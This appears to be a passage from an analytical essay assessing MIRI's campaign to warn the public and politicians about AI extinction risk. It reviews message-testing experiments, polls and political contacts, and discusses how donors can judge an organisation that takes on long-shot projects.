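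Emotional tone may also matter. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening descriptions of the risk raised people's estimates of it the most and most clearly increased support for a six-month pause. Hopeful descriptions increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made people think regulation would work. Soares calls himself an optimist and tells audiences there is still time, so MIRI's message contains some hope, though the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't convey it.

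In two other tests of what would make people act, extinction came last. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, about five weeks after the book came out. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, three per theme, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst overall. Extinction ranked as high as fourth only among people aged 18 to 24.

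This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked one has no effect. One of the 18 would come last even if all of them persuaded people. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and wanted to find a way to mobilise the public. They also argued that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would grab people's attention and then make them defensive, because people resist reminders of their own death. They based this on psychological theory and did not test the slogan.

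The second test is stronger because it randomised people. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, described its plan in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund. The group would show different people different harms from AI, then measure what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

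The post's author adds that the largest international group campaigning on human extinction from AI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town against one data centre collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The author also cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. This claim is doubtful, because Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60 percent.

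In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one order of topics worked with all the groups, starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophe. MIRI's homepage uses the reverse order, but AI StopWatch mixes everyday subjects with extinction, largely in line with these findings.

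None of these experiments used MIRI's own texts, but they are still a problem for its strategy, because a blunt warning about extinction seems to be a poor way to get ordinary people to act. The problem is smaller than it looks because, as Duleba argued, a mild message can't justify closing an industry. A petition against noisy data centres may gather a million signatures and lead to rules that do nothing about superintelligence. Engagious tested support for "safety guardrails", which are also much less than a halt.

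Duleba's main audience was also officials, and a message that bores the public may still work on them. The Forum post argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction, but it acknowledges that the campaign group ControlAI used that message to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

Testing messages also raises a question of honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. It objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. Howe's rules would stop MIRI from doing that. MIRI could use such research to choose which of its beliefs to explain first, but not to raise a worry it doesn't share.

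### Politicians

The documented contacts with politicians are few and hard to interpret. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), an event notice, says that people had cited the book in the US Congress and the House of Lords. It doesn't say who cited it or why, and a politician may cite a book because it changed their mind or because it supports what they already think.

According to MIRI, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation" on 30 April 2026. He listed experts' warnings and asked why countries had not agreed on an AI treaty as they had on nuclear weapons. This is close to MIRI's own position, and MIRI also makes the comparison with nuclear weapons. But MIRI did not claim to have inspired the forum when it reported on it in its newsletter.

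Sanders said of the Senate, "There has been no serious discussion about this existential threat." Seven weeks earlier, Soares had told an audience at Harvard that people in Washington still thought the issue was jobs and the economy, according to The Tech. Both men wanted Congress to take the danger seriously, and both thought Congress had barely begun to do so, nearly two years after Duleba published the strategy and about six months after the book came out.

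### Who gets the credit

Calls to slow AI multiplied in the summer and autumn of 2026, but much of the increase has explanations other than MIRI's work. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk a year before Duleba's strategy appeared, so he did not first learn of the danger from the Briefing. In June the company asked only for the option of a pause, so that society and alignment research could keep up, which is a smaller request than a halt that might last decades. The July attack on Hugging Face gave people who had never heard of MIRI a reason to worry. Other groups were also campaigning at the time, some with milder messages.

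Polls don't settle whether MIRI's explainers changed public opinion either. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. MIRI uses a similar phrase, but the voters were choosing between two options that the pollster gave them. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In July 2023, before MIRI had published any of its new explainers, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Crediting MIRI with today's opinion would require evidence that concern rose faster among people who had encountered its arguments than among people who hadn't.

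MIRI's influence could also be larger than these measurements suggest. A survey taken right after a talk would miss an effect as slow as the one Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had on the students Scott Alexander meets. The harm could be larger too. MacAskill thought the TIME article had put off a potential donor, and nobody knows how many other people reacted the same way.

### What MIRI told its donors

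MIRI had said that sceptical donors could reasonably wait for a proper fundraising appeal. When it made one a year later, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what their donations would fund. One wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. This reader assumed that MIRI kept its work private because publishing it might be dangerous, and thought this made sense when raising money from a few rich donors but not from the public.

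A staff member answered that secrecy wasn't the main reason. MIRI wanted to stay free to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification of each one". The staff member said that insisting on clear chains of cause and effect would rule out projects nobody else was trying, and that donors who wanted a known product should give MIRI less.

The reader wasn't satisfied, writing that plenty of other charities change projects often and still explain to donors what worked and how they know. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were worth meeting. The staff member said that the book "feels like a slam dunk", but didn't say how anyone had measured this. They added that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances had turned out to be fairly accurate, that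 projects did better when one person with a clear vision owned them, and that they couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge future projects.

Donors have difficulty judging organisations that take on long shots. Suppose one organisation picks projects with a 10 percent chance of success, and another picks projects with a 2 percent chance. After five projects, the better organisation has a 59 percent chance of having no successes, and the worse one a 90 percent chance. A donor who sees five failures has therefore learned little about which organisation it is funding. This supports the staff member's view that donors shouldn't demand a success from every project.

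It also makes the staff member's claim about accurate estimates more important, because a donor could check it. MIRI could write down each project's chances in advance and publish them with the results, including the failures. The reader's question about goals is harder to answer for a book than for software, but MIRI could at least find out whether its texts persuade people. The Briefing takes about four minutes to read. Researchers could give it to a random half of a few thousand people, give the others something unrelated, and ask all of them a month later whether they supported a worldwide halt. Social Change Lab budgeted $52,750 for its whole project, including trials in two countries, a historical study and interviews with campaigners. That is less than one percent of the $6.5 million or more MIRI expected to spend in 2025.
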